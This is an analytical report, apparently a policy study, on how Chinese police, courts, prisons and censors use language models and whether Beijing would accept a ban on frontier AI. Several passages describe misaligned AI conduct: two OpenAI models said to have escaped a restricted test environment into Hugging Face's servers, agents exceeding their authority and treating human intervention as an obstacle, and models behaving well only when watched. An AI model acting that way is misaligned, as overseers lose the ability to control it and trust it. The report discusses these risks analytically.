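A ban would conflict with another part of the document, in which the State Council seeks to support adoption through research on basic AI theory and more efficient training, breakthroughs in AI chips, and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The draft agreement would restrict most of this. Beijing could spend years spreading existing tools under AI Plus, but it would have to abandon much of the plan's work on improving them. These research goals are good evidence that the Chinese government expects better models, but weaker evidence that it wants them for the police, because the same research serves factories, hospitals and farms.

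### Language models in police stations

Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek models. Ryan and colleagues collected these announcements, which mention risk assessment, dispatch and data analysis. The police of Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, gave more detail than most. Their platform takes in video feeds and sensor readings, and they use it to analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles when deciding where to send officers. Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain in February 2025, only weeks after the model came out. Either adding an existing model to such a system is easy, or the city announced the change before the work was finished, or both.

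An announcement shows that a bureau has installed a model, but not that officers rely on it. Ryan and colleagues caution that officials and vendors both have an incentive to exaggerate so that they look advanced and in line with national policy. The researchers judge that generative AI in the City Brains is still at an early stage. Pudong, whose system is among the largest, has not announced any use of LLMs.

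Much of what companies are now trying to sell to the police is not a general model. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reported on a Tiandy camera at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026. It estimated the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people after they had stood in front of it for about ten seconds. Tiandy suggested four cameras for a waiting room of two dozen suspects. The company claimed accuracy above 90 per cent but published no test to support the figure. Even if the figure is right, one reading in ten could be wrong, which is a lot for a device that highlights in red the people it judges abnormal.

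Exhibitors also showed analysis that uses LLMs, but their sales pitch was that police forces, which are short of frontline officers, would need fewer of them. Wuxi's police robots serve the same purpose. Ji describes robots that answer questions about household registration and immigration over several turns of conversation, and robotic dogs that can look over a scene before officers enter. State media report that these are in use. The police also plan to have the robots patrol residential areas on their own and report incidents to the command centre, with officers watching through augmented-reality glasses. More capable AI would probably help a robot patrol a crowded courtyard, so a freeze would hinder this plan more than it would hinder the robots that answer questions.

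### Prosecutors, courts and prisons

Prosecutors and courts appear to have gone further with LLMs than the police, perhaps because nearly all their work is text. Shanghai's prosecutors began training models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. In Anhui province, an iFlyTek system handles theft, injury, traffic and dangerous-driving cases. Officials report that it cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent.

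Judges in Shenzhen have had a similar assistant since 2024. It covers 85 steps, from filing a case to producing documents, and drafts the judgment once the judge has confirmed the key facts. Ryan and colleagues found that it was limited to civil and commercial suits, though the court intends to extend it to every type of case. By October 2024, iFlyTek's own LLM, Spark, was in use at 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts.

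These systems save time but can hardly produce more convictions. A stronger model might draft a better indictment, but prosecutors already win nearly every case. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

Retraining such a system would not require a large run either. If each of Shanghai's 200,000 documents were 10,000 tokens long, training a 72-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the draft agreement's reporting threshold.

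Prisons use LLMs mainly to build profiles. The prison administration of Fujian province stated in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to combine inmates' communication records, family backgrounds and risk reports into a "knowledge graph", a map of how people and facts are connected. It wants to use the graph to predict trends and adjust how guards manage each prisoner. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan described a platform that writes a correction plan for each person and warns staff about unusual emotions. Existing models can write such plans, but both accounts come from the institutions themselves, with no evidence that the predictions are right.

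### Censoring pictures as well as words

Censors have long searched text for forbidden words, but a photograph of a protest may contain none. Ryan and colleagues tested whether Chinese models treat such pictures differently from others. They collected 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen Square massacre, Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement) and protests over Tibet and Xinjiang, and added three control groups of 10 to 20 harmless images each, for a total of about 200. They asked each model to describe each image and explain its likely meaning in English, Simplified Chinese (the script of the mainland) and Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong), and ran every test three times.

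They tested four Chinese models (Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, Zhipu's GLM 4.5V and DeepSeek VL2) and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran Qwen and GLM each through an American host and through a Singapore-based service run by the model's developer, which makes it possible to separate what a model has learned from filters that a company places around it.

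The host made a large difference to how many prompts the models answered. Through Alibaba's service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive images, and the error messages showed that software was screening both the question and the answer. On the American host, it answered 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in Simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in Traditional Chinese. The remaining refusals came from the model itself, so some of the censorship is probably in its weights. Through its developer's service, GLM returned blanks for every picture of Party leaders or Uyghur protests, but it answered nearly everything on the American host.

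When the Chinese models did answer, they often left things out. When shown pictures of Tiananmen, they tended to avoid words such as "crackdown" and "reform", while Ernie, GLM and Qwen wrote of order and unity. Ernie described the persecution of Falun Gong when asked in English about a photograph of the group's protest in London, but warned the reader to resist cults when asked in Simplified Chinese. DeepSeek's results were inconclusive because its model was small and may not have understood the pictures. ChatGPT was also cautious on some topics, and Gemini was the most open.

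The test measures what chatbots tell their users, not what a platform can find among its users' posts. But a model that avoids the word "crackdown" selectively has recognised the pictures that call for it, and a censor could use that ability to find and delete them. The filters around the models were much cruder. Qwen refused 15 per cent of a control group, mostly pictures of foreign protests such as those of Black Lives Matter and Indian farmers, through Alibaba's service, and none through the American host. So the model could already handle pictures that the filter could not distinguish from Chinese dissent. Censors could gain some precision by making better use of the models they have.

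A leaked dataset suggests that someone is trying to do this with text. Global Voices, an international news site, reported in 2025 that it held 300 gigabytes of files, with 133,000 pieces of content and instructions for an LLM to classify and rank sensitive material. The instructions list 38 categories for posts, from culture and sports to politics. The files average more than two megabytes per item, hundreds of times the length of a news article, so they must contain much besides the posts.

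Nobody has established who made the dataset or whether a working system uses it. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, expects an LLM trained on such instructions to censor much more efficiently and in finer detail than keyword filters and manual review do. The leak is good evidence that a developer has tried the idea, but it does not show that a platform has replaced its reviewers.

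Existing models could save a platform a lot of labour. In the job advertisements for reviewers that Ryan and colleagues read, the most common salary was between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each item gets through about 2,900 in an eight-hour day. The server described in the previous section, with eight H20 chips and a DeepSeek model from 2024, could read almost 70,000 documents a day. That is about as many as 24 reviewers could read, and their combined wages would be up to 144,000 yuan a month. Satire and coded speech are harder to judge. A stronger model would help with them, but someone would still have to tell it when the Party decided that a new joke was subversive.

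### Languages with few readers

Censors are weakest in minority languages. Ryan and colleagues cite official figures showing that China has about 12 million Uyghurs, some 6 million each of Tibetans and Mongolians, and 1.7 million ethnic Koreans, and some members of each group do not use its language. This market is too small to interest companies, so DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages badly.

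The state is paying for the work instead. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds LLMs in all four languages. One of its aims is to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect posts, pictures and videos, assess their mood and warn the authorities. The laboratory also wants to apply the technology to countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme, where millions of people speak the same languages. Ryan and colleagues describe the monitoring systems as under development, with some already being tested.

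Publicly known work is furthest along for Tibetan. The Lhasa government announced a project on Tibetan LLMs in June 2025, and in September the local branch of China Mobile sought a contractor to move one onto Huawei servers. By December a Tibetan model had launched and was awaiting registration with regulators, according to Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025). A language model like this is the main part of a monitoring system, but not yet a complete one.

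The Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the summer of 2026, has increased the demand. It requires platforms to delete and report content that undermines ethnic unity, and tells local governments to improve their early warnings of ethnic trouble. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that AI cannot yet meet these requirements. The models they tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. They also find that the state has made progress in collecting minority-language data, but that this progress is not reaching the commercial models people use.

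A better tool for monitoring Uyghur and Tibetan is the best example so far of something the security state wants and does not have, but it is not clear that a frontier ban would withhold it. The obstacles are a shortage of text and a lack of commercial interest, and with so little text, the extra training would be small. A larger general model usually learns a rare language better from the same material, so a freeze might leave monitoring in these languages permanently worse than in Chinese. But a laboratory could still improve it a good deal by collecting more text and adapting an existing model.

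### Patents for predicting unrest

In February 2026 the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language, described a series of patents for systems that would warn of unrest. The Fujian Police Academy published one in December 2025. Its system uses AI to analyze sound recordings, camera footage and official reports so that police learn of a "potential mass incident", the official term for a protest, strike or riot, as the crowd begins to form. If the system misses an incident, it reanalyzes the recordings to improve its detection.

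Other inventors want to judge individuals. Guizhou Normal University proposed a system that would assess people by their personality, long-term emotional state and "exposure to negative cultural influences", as well as by criminal record, drug use, mental illness and quarrels with relatives. A law university in Chongqing designed a system to assess petitioners, people who bring grievances against officials to the government. Sensors in the meeting room would monitor sound and video for strong emotion, and the system would add facts about the petitioner's life. It would rate someone as high-risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had had no steady job for over a year, or had not left home for seven days.

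Several of the patents rely on reports from grid workers. Huawei's system would determine exactly where a grid worker took a photograph. A state laboratory in Henan proposed combining government records, social media and video to track "focus groups", including migrant workers and people on parole, and using LLMs for part of the monitoring.

A patent shows that someone had an idea and thought it worth the filing fee. Chinese universities and companies have many reasons to file patents, and the China Media Project treats full deployment as an open question. Whether anyone can predict unrest this way is a separate question. The inventors name models that already exist, which is the most useful detail for judging the effect of a ban. Guizhou's design uses OpenAI's GPT models for its reasoning, a company in Shenzhen chose Meta's Llama, and others mention DeepSeek, Ernie and Spark. The Chongqing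 rules about comments and jobs barely need AI, since a clerk could apply them with a spreadsheet.

The patents therefore support half of the view. Inventors believe the state wants general models for predicting unrest, and they are probably right, because early warning is in the national plan. But they designed their systems around models that were already available, so a ban that allowed those models would allow the systems too.

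### What Chinese accounts asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI has published some of the few records of how people with apparent links to the Chinese state use LLMs. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts that the company banned. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan platforms such as X, Facebook and YouTube for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of people's journeys.

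Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used either tool. The travel warning would not need an LLM, because it matches names across two lists, much as the Hunan police platform already did with hotel guests. Other users tried to find out who funded an X account critical of the government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but got only public information.

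Four months later, OpenAI reported a much larger operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and dozens of tactics, from mass complaints about dissidents' accounts to forged documents. The staff also ran AI models, mostly Chinese ones, on their own equipment. When ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators appear to have gone ahead without it.

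This is stronger evidence than a patent or a sales brochure because the user was writing for superiors, not the public. Officials also exaggerate to superiors, but OpenAI found online activity that fitted some of the tactics. The case shows that police used general models in real operations without depending on an American company for them, and that people still did much of the work.

The requests remained ordinary in 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants asked for code to automate logins, lists of usernames extracted from text, and polished versions of their work reports.

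This evidence covers only what users typed into ChatGPT, which is officially unavailable in China. OpenAI describes the October cases as individual use, not adoption by institutions. Agencies with more sensitive work would run a local model, where no foreign company could read their requests. OpenAI also has a stake in the subject, since it cites such cases when it urges the American government to support what it calls democratic AI.

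### Which uses need a better model

The table lists the main uses, the strongest evidence that each exists, and what would improve each most. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Use | Strongest evidence of use | What would improve it most |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising files, drafting judgments | In use, by courts' and prosecutors' own accounts | Wider use of existing models |
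| Checking prosecutors' decisions | In use in Shanghai | Wider use of existing models |
| Sorting posts and pictures | In use; LLM dataset of unknown origin | Existing models, with some gain from better ones |
| Monitoring minority languages | In development and testing | More text and further training |
| Warning of crowds or risky petitioners | Patents | More sensors and records |
| General models watching all cameras | Announced in part | Cheaper models and more chips |
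| Robots patrolling by themselves | Planned in Wuxi | Better models and machines |
| Agents running whole investigations | None | Better models |

Summarising case files is the clearest example of work that needs no new model, because ordinary LLMs have done it adequately for years. Officers need a secure server, permission to use it and records worth summarising. A ban could slow chip purchases, but it would not make the summaries worse.

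Watching video with a general model is different because the police lack the computing power for it. They would gain most from a model that is no more capable than today's but costs a tenth as much to run. The draft agreement restricts research on better chips and on making general-purpose AI cheaper to train, so a ban could seriously hinder this use even if the police don't need more capable AI.

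An agent that runs an investigation would need the most capable AI. An officer might give it a person's name and leave it to search travel, bank and phone records, pick out the associates who matter, request more data, drop false leads and write up the case. The evidence doesn't show that any Chinese police force has such a system. It would be very valuable to the police because the country's hundreds of millions of cameras produce far more leads than detectives can follow.

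Long tasks are hard because mistakes add up. Suppose an investigation takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish correctly in 37 per cent of cases. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent per step increases that to 90 per cent. An improvement too small to notice in a summary could therefore determine whether the police can let the agent work on a case unsupervised. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody checks the work, so it exaggerates the problem for a force whose officers review each stage.

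Some of that improvement would come even under a ban. Engineers could connect an existing model to more databases, divide the investigation into shorter tasks, or have a second model check the first. None of this requires a new training run, and police-specific work would probably count as a permitted application. Models that already write most of the code at the leading AI companies can presumably query a police database and follow up a phone number. A local bureau may be limited because the strongest models belong to foreign companies and the ones it can run on its own servers are weaker.

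This view therefore depends heavily on the date of a ban. A freeze in 2023 would have left the police with chatbots that could barely handle a long file. A freeze now would leave them with DeepSeek and its successors, and each year of development before an agreement moves more entries in the table's last column from "better models" to "wider use". The security services would lose the most if a ban came before a model that can run an investigation was available in China, and very little if it came afterwards.

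## The view that fear for Party rule would push Beijing toward limits

On this view, the Chinese Communist Party values its own survival above any police tool, and AI that nobody could control would endanger the Party along with everyone else. Under the draft agreement, the police would keep their cameras, filters and current language models. Beijing would have its own reasons to support a ban, because it would lose some future improvements to these tools but escape a threat to its rule.

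Suppose, for illustration, that China's leaders think better AI would lower the Party's chance of losing power over the next twenty years from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. They should still prefer to do without it if they see more than about a 2 per cent chance that it would escape human control and end Party rule. This argument is much stronger for a worldwide halt than for a halt by China alone, because an American system could still escape if only China stopped, and the Party would have given up its two percentage points for little.

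Whether fear would push Beijing toward limits also depends on what leaders fear. They may fear hostile use, in which an enemy turns AI against China, for example to spread rumours or break into a power grid, or they may fear a loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims nobody gave it and nobody can stop it. Building stronger Chinese AI is a natural answer to hostile use, but it could make a loss of control more likely.

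### Who makes the argument

No author seems to have set out the whole argument in print. Scher and colleagues say only that leaders who understood the danger would find the will to act. That claim could apply to any government and doesn't rely on the Party's wish to stay in power.

The American economics blogger Noah Smith writes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". He treats fear as a way to change Beijing's mind, but evidently doesn't think Beijing is frightened enough yet.

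Puel (2026) writes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. That need could lead Beijing to accept limits, but it could also lead the Party to race ahead. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin rejects the common belief that China would carry on if the United States slowed down. If he is right, a shared halt is possible, but fear for Party rule need not be the reason.

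### Rules that already restrict AI for political reasons

Beijing already makes AI companies accept costs and delays for the sake of political control. Ryan and colleagues argue that such control is much of what "AI safety" means in China. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes the two easy to merge. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI called for systems that were "safe, reliable and controllable". The leadership has since made AI safety part of its Comprehensive National Security Concept, which treats political, economic, technological and social risks as one system. Under this concept, a safe model upholds "core socialist values" and does not threaten stability.

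Ryan and colleagues grant that policing algorithms and automated welfare decisions have harmed people in democracies. They think China differs in intent, because its regulators design their controls to protect the state. This slightly oversimplifies Chinese rules, which also cover discrimination and violations of other people's rights. But the political requirements are explicit, and no company can opt out of them.

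One of the main instruments is the algorithm registry. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The 2022 rules for recommendation feeds let it file up to ten working days after launch, so the filing is formally a notification. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must also pass a government security assessment. Ryan and colleagues describe the registry and the assessment together as a pre-approval system that keeps politically unacceptable models from reaching the public.

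The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 2023, forbid companies' models from producing, among other things, anything that incites "subversion of state power" or harms the national image. A 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns such rules into tests. Before training, a developer must reject any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". The developer then checks at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and 96 per cent of them must pass. If software does the sampling, the pass mark is 98 per cent. The finished model is tested against a bank of at least 2,000 questions across 31 categories of risk, and in a random test of 1,000 questions.

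These tests allow a lot of forbidden material in the training data. A developer using 14.8 trillion tokens of text, as DeepSeek did for V3, could pass the manual check with 4 per cent of it unacceptable. That would be about 590 billion tokens if the items were of similar length. A model can therefore learn a good deal about the Tiananmen Square massacre before its developer trains it to avoid the subject. This is consistent with how Chinese models responded to sensitive pictures in the tests by Ryan and colleagues.

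So the rules limit what a model may output to the public, but not its capabilities. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can train a model of any size, and a ministry can use it internally, without complying with the measures. Chinese officials also run the whole system themselves. The draft agreement would require an American inspector to approve some Chinese training runs, and the registry is no evidence that Beijing would accept that.

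### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. Its title, as given in Caixin's *State Security Minister Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance* (2026), calls for a "security barrier" around AI and for its healthy and orderly development. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, describes the essay as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI so far.

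*China's Minister of State Security* (2026), on the financial site JRJ, sets out in full the six risks Chen lists. The table's last column is a judgement about a frontier ban, which Chen does not discuss.

| Risk | Chen's main examples | Likely effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up conflict | Small, because existing models can do this |
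| Cyberattack | Models that find flaws in software and carry out attacks by themselves | Would slow further improvement in attacks |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies that mine data; Chinese users who put secrets into foreign AI products | Small |
| Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, export controls and closed software | Might preserve the American lead |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility, outdated laws | Small |
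| War | Algorithms that select targets and speed up decisions | Would slow further improvement in weapons |

Political security is the official term for the safety of Party rule, its institutions and its ideology. Chen puts it first, and notes that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. Chen warns of "hostile forces" who use cheap generated content to wage "public-opinion war" and "cognitive warfare". In this account, the AI does what its users want. The remedy would be better detection and censorship, and a ban on more capable models would leave the propagandists with the tools they already have.

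The section on cyberattacks offers more support for a ban. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking has entered a stage of "AI against AI". If Chen expects American attackers to improve faster than Chinese defenders, a worldwide freeze would help China. But it would also leave the American models in use while stopping China from building a better one, so an official might reasonably prefer to catch up first, and the same is true of weapons.

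Chen's fourth risk is that countries ahead in AI use national security as a pretext to keep others from advanced technology. This is an argument against a ban, because a treaty that stopped everyone at today's level, with American inspectors in Chinese data centres, could look like a stricter version of the same policy. Negotiators would have to persuade Beijing that the limits bound the United States just as tightly.

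Only the fifth risk, to social governance, has much to do with AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. Even there, Chen is concerned with bias, privacy and who is responsible for an automated decision. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) that the essay does not mention human extinction. She concludes that Beijing more immediately fears that people will use the technology to tear society apart.

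Chen's recommendations fit that reading. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning. Chen also wants faster legislation on AI research, development, use and oversight, which could in principle limit training. But Chen also calls for more research into the principles of AI and into its chips and software, some of which the draft agreement would restrict. The minister also has an interest in the outcome, because security agencies would probably do much of the new reviewing and monitoring.

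The essay's opening pages give even more weight to development. In David Cowhig's translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), Chen treats AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the main driving force and security as "the baseline requirement". The essay appeared in the same week that Beijing dismissed American calls to slow AI development (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026).

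### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

Two months later, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's main journal of theory, printed a different kind of warning. Officials read the journal for guidance on doctrine. Its issue of 16 November 2026 carried *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), signed Qing Yuan. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster until they far exceed human abilities.

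Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show "signs of breaking away from human constraints", and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect. There could even be "major security risks that threaten human survival". This warning is a single sentence at the end of a list of cross-border dangers that also includes faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan introduces it as the more alarming danger and adds that no country can deal with such risks alone.

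Readers disagreed about how much this meant. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects some of their reactions. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A more cautious reading is that the journal was expressing its own view and that policy has not changed. The post also points out that Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down.

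Some of the disagreement is about Qing Yuan's term *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take to mean a looser "intelligence burst", perhaps just a rapid surge in what AI can do. A Chinese finance column, Yu Huashen's *Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (2026), uses *zhineng baozha* for AI that automates its own improvement. *Baozha* is the ordinary word for an explosion, while *baofa* can also describe an eruption or an epidemic.

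The rest of the article favours the stronger reading. Qing Yuan describes AI as a technology that can improve itself through repeated revision, and writes that advanced agents already show signs of continual "self-evolution". The choice between "burst" and "explosion" affects only how the danger would arise. Under either translation, Qing Yuan warns of goals that differ from human expectations and a threat to human survival.

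The editors included the passage deliberately. The journal's website repeated it on 27 November in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). The website had also discussed loss of control in July, in Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). Zhong was writing about two OpenAI models that broke out of their restricted environment during a test of their hacking skills and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test.

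Zhong explains how an AI with no malice could do great harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong quotes a sceptic, Yann LeCun, but sides with those who call the danger real. Zhong concludes that people must by no means refuse to develop or use AI, and should govern it better as they go. The commentary presents the incident as proof that the American approach pays too little attention to safety, so the lesson is partly that China's approach is sounder.

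Qing Yuan's remedies are similar. The article calls for red lines, systems for monitoring and emergency response, and AI that always stays under human control. It also says that industry should have room to experiment, that each country should be free to choose its own form of regulation, and that cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A frontier ban would impose one set of limits on every country in the most sensitive area. Qing Yuan's account of the danger is good evidence that the fear has reached an important Party journal, but the article proposes much less than a ban.

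### Others who fear losing control

Xi Jinping has endorsed the goal of human control, which gives it more authority than an article in *Qiushi* could. He told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, according to Chen Zhimin's *Three Paths for China to Lead Global AI Governance* (2026) in the *People's Daily*. Zhong and Qing Yuan both repeat the wording almost exactly. Xi's sentence also calls for preventing misuse, so officials can quote it whether they fear hostile use or loss of control. In the next sentence, Xi opposes stretching the idea of national security too far in AI.

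Some Chinese specialists are more specific about how people could lose control of AI. Fang Binxing, widely known as the father of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China, spoke about this at a conference on 20 November. Guangming Online's *How to Draw Boundaries for AI Agents* (2026) reported his concern that an agent could exceed its authority even when nothing in it is broken. The agent would not need to be conscious. If it gave more weight to its goal than to its limits, it would treat human intervention as an obstacle. Fang blames reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results and can weaken its adherence to rules along the way.

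Fang proposes four limits on AI. It may not rewrite its final goals, approve its own upgrades, build up a self-expanding supply of resources, or widen its own permissions. It may still plan its own work, improve itself, and use resources and tools.

These limits would allow much more capable AI. Unlike the draft agreement, Fang's rule on upgrades would permit a training run of any size as long as a person had signed for it. That person could be an official in Beijing, with no foreign inspector present.

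Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre of the industry ministry, is more doubtful that such controls would work. In *What Kind of Artificial General Intelligence Do We Need?* (2026), a *Guangming Daily* essay on AI with abilities as broad as a person's, Fan argues that developers can't simply add guardrails after building the system. Models may behave well when they detect that someone is watching, and an attacker needs only one path that the defenders missed. Fan also argues that the consequences of failed constraints are worse in more general systems.

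Fan comes close to arguing for stopping, but does not do so. Fan criticises both those who push for more capable AI and those who call for a pause, because both argue about how capable AI should become. Fan wants them to ask whether people can observe a system, trace what it did and constrain it. Applied strictly, that test might keep the most capable models out of use for years, but Fan presents it as a condition for using general AI and says explicitly that it is not a rejection of the technology.

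The clearest preference for going slowly is in China Daily's interview *Superintelligence development*, whose full headline ends "Better slow than sorry". The interviewee distinguishes general AI, a tool with broad uses, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and might be "super-malevolent". The newspaper notes that the views are not necessarily its own. State media have also reported foreign warnings. In September, Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Readers in China can therefore find the argument easily, but its publication does not show that the newspapers endorse it.

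### What each text recommends

| Text | Main fear | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Yixin's essay, September | Hostile use and foreign monopoly | Reviews, monitoring, laws, more Chinese research |
| Zhong's commentary, July | Losing control | Govern AI while developing it |
| Fan's essay, November | Losing control | Make general AI traceable and controllable before use |
| Qing Yuan's article, November | Both | Red lines, human control, room for industry |
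| Fang's speech, November | Losing control | Four limits on what agents may do |
| China Daily's interview | Losing control | Go slowly on superintelligence |

The official who runs a security ministry writes the least about losing control. This weakens the view, because fear for Party rule should have persuaded a minister responsible for political security first. Chen does show that the Party sees AI as a threat to its rule. But someone who expects hostile forces to attack with AI has good reason to want better AI for defence, and a freeze would prevent that.

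People who fear losing control of AI have a better reason to want a shared halt. An AI system that escaped in California could harm China however strict Chinese rules were, and Qing Yuan accepts that no country can handle such risks alone. They do not call for a ban because they still expect rules, monitoring and better design to work. They would support a halt only if they concluded that nobody knows how to control the next generation of systems and that nobody will learn in time.

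Chinese companies don't act as if Beijing had reached that conclusion. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to expect AI to match human ability but to give little thought to AI that far exceeds it. Beijing could restrict work on self-improving AI at home without waiting for a treaty.

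Published texts may understate the fear, however. An official who privately favoured a halt would have little reason to say so before negotiations, when admitting alarm could weaken China's position. The evidence would be stronger if a senior leader linked the loss of control to political security and called for a limit on training.

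## The view that growth and rivalry decide Beijing's answer

When Chinese officials and state advisers answered American calls to slow AI down in 2026, they talked about development, cooperation and safety. State media added accusations about American motives. None of them mentioned policing or censorship. The simplest explanation is that surveillance hardly affects Beijing's decision. China wants AI for its economy and its armed forces, and it suspects that Americans who urge restraint are trying to protect their lead.

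The public statements are good evidence that growth and rivalry matter to Beijing. The omission of surveillance from those statements is much weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, because few governments would cite domestic surveillance as their reason for refusing a treaty.

### What officials said

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, after Donald Trump visited China in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

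Xi set out China's position more fully in Shanghai on 17 July, in the speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in which he called for permanent human control of AI. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, list four points. Xi started with openness and innovation, including open-source AI, then turned to security and control. The other two were mutual learning among civilisations and better global governance. Xi also opposed putting one country's security above that of others, which in context sounds like a complaint about American export controls. According to Hong Kong's Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau (2026), he called AI an important driver of shared prosperity and common security.

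Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the same conference. Offering its technology to that many partners gives China a diplomatic reason to keep improving it.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Guo replied two days later, telling reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development.

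Later accounts make this short reply sound more specific than it was. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as a way to preserve American technological supremacy. Guo may well have meant that, but it does not appear in the words Xinhua quotes.

Xi went to Washington later that month and asked for AI safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that after three days of talks, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue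 amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. So Beijing was willing to discuss risks and report accidents in the same month that it rejected a slowdown.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention guardrails or military AI, and the only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for relations in general.

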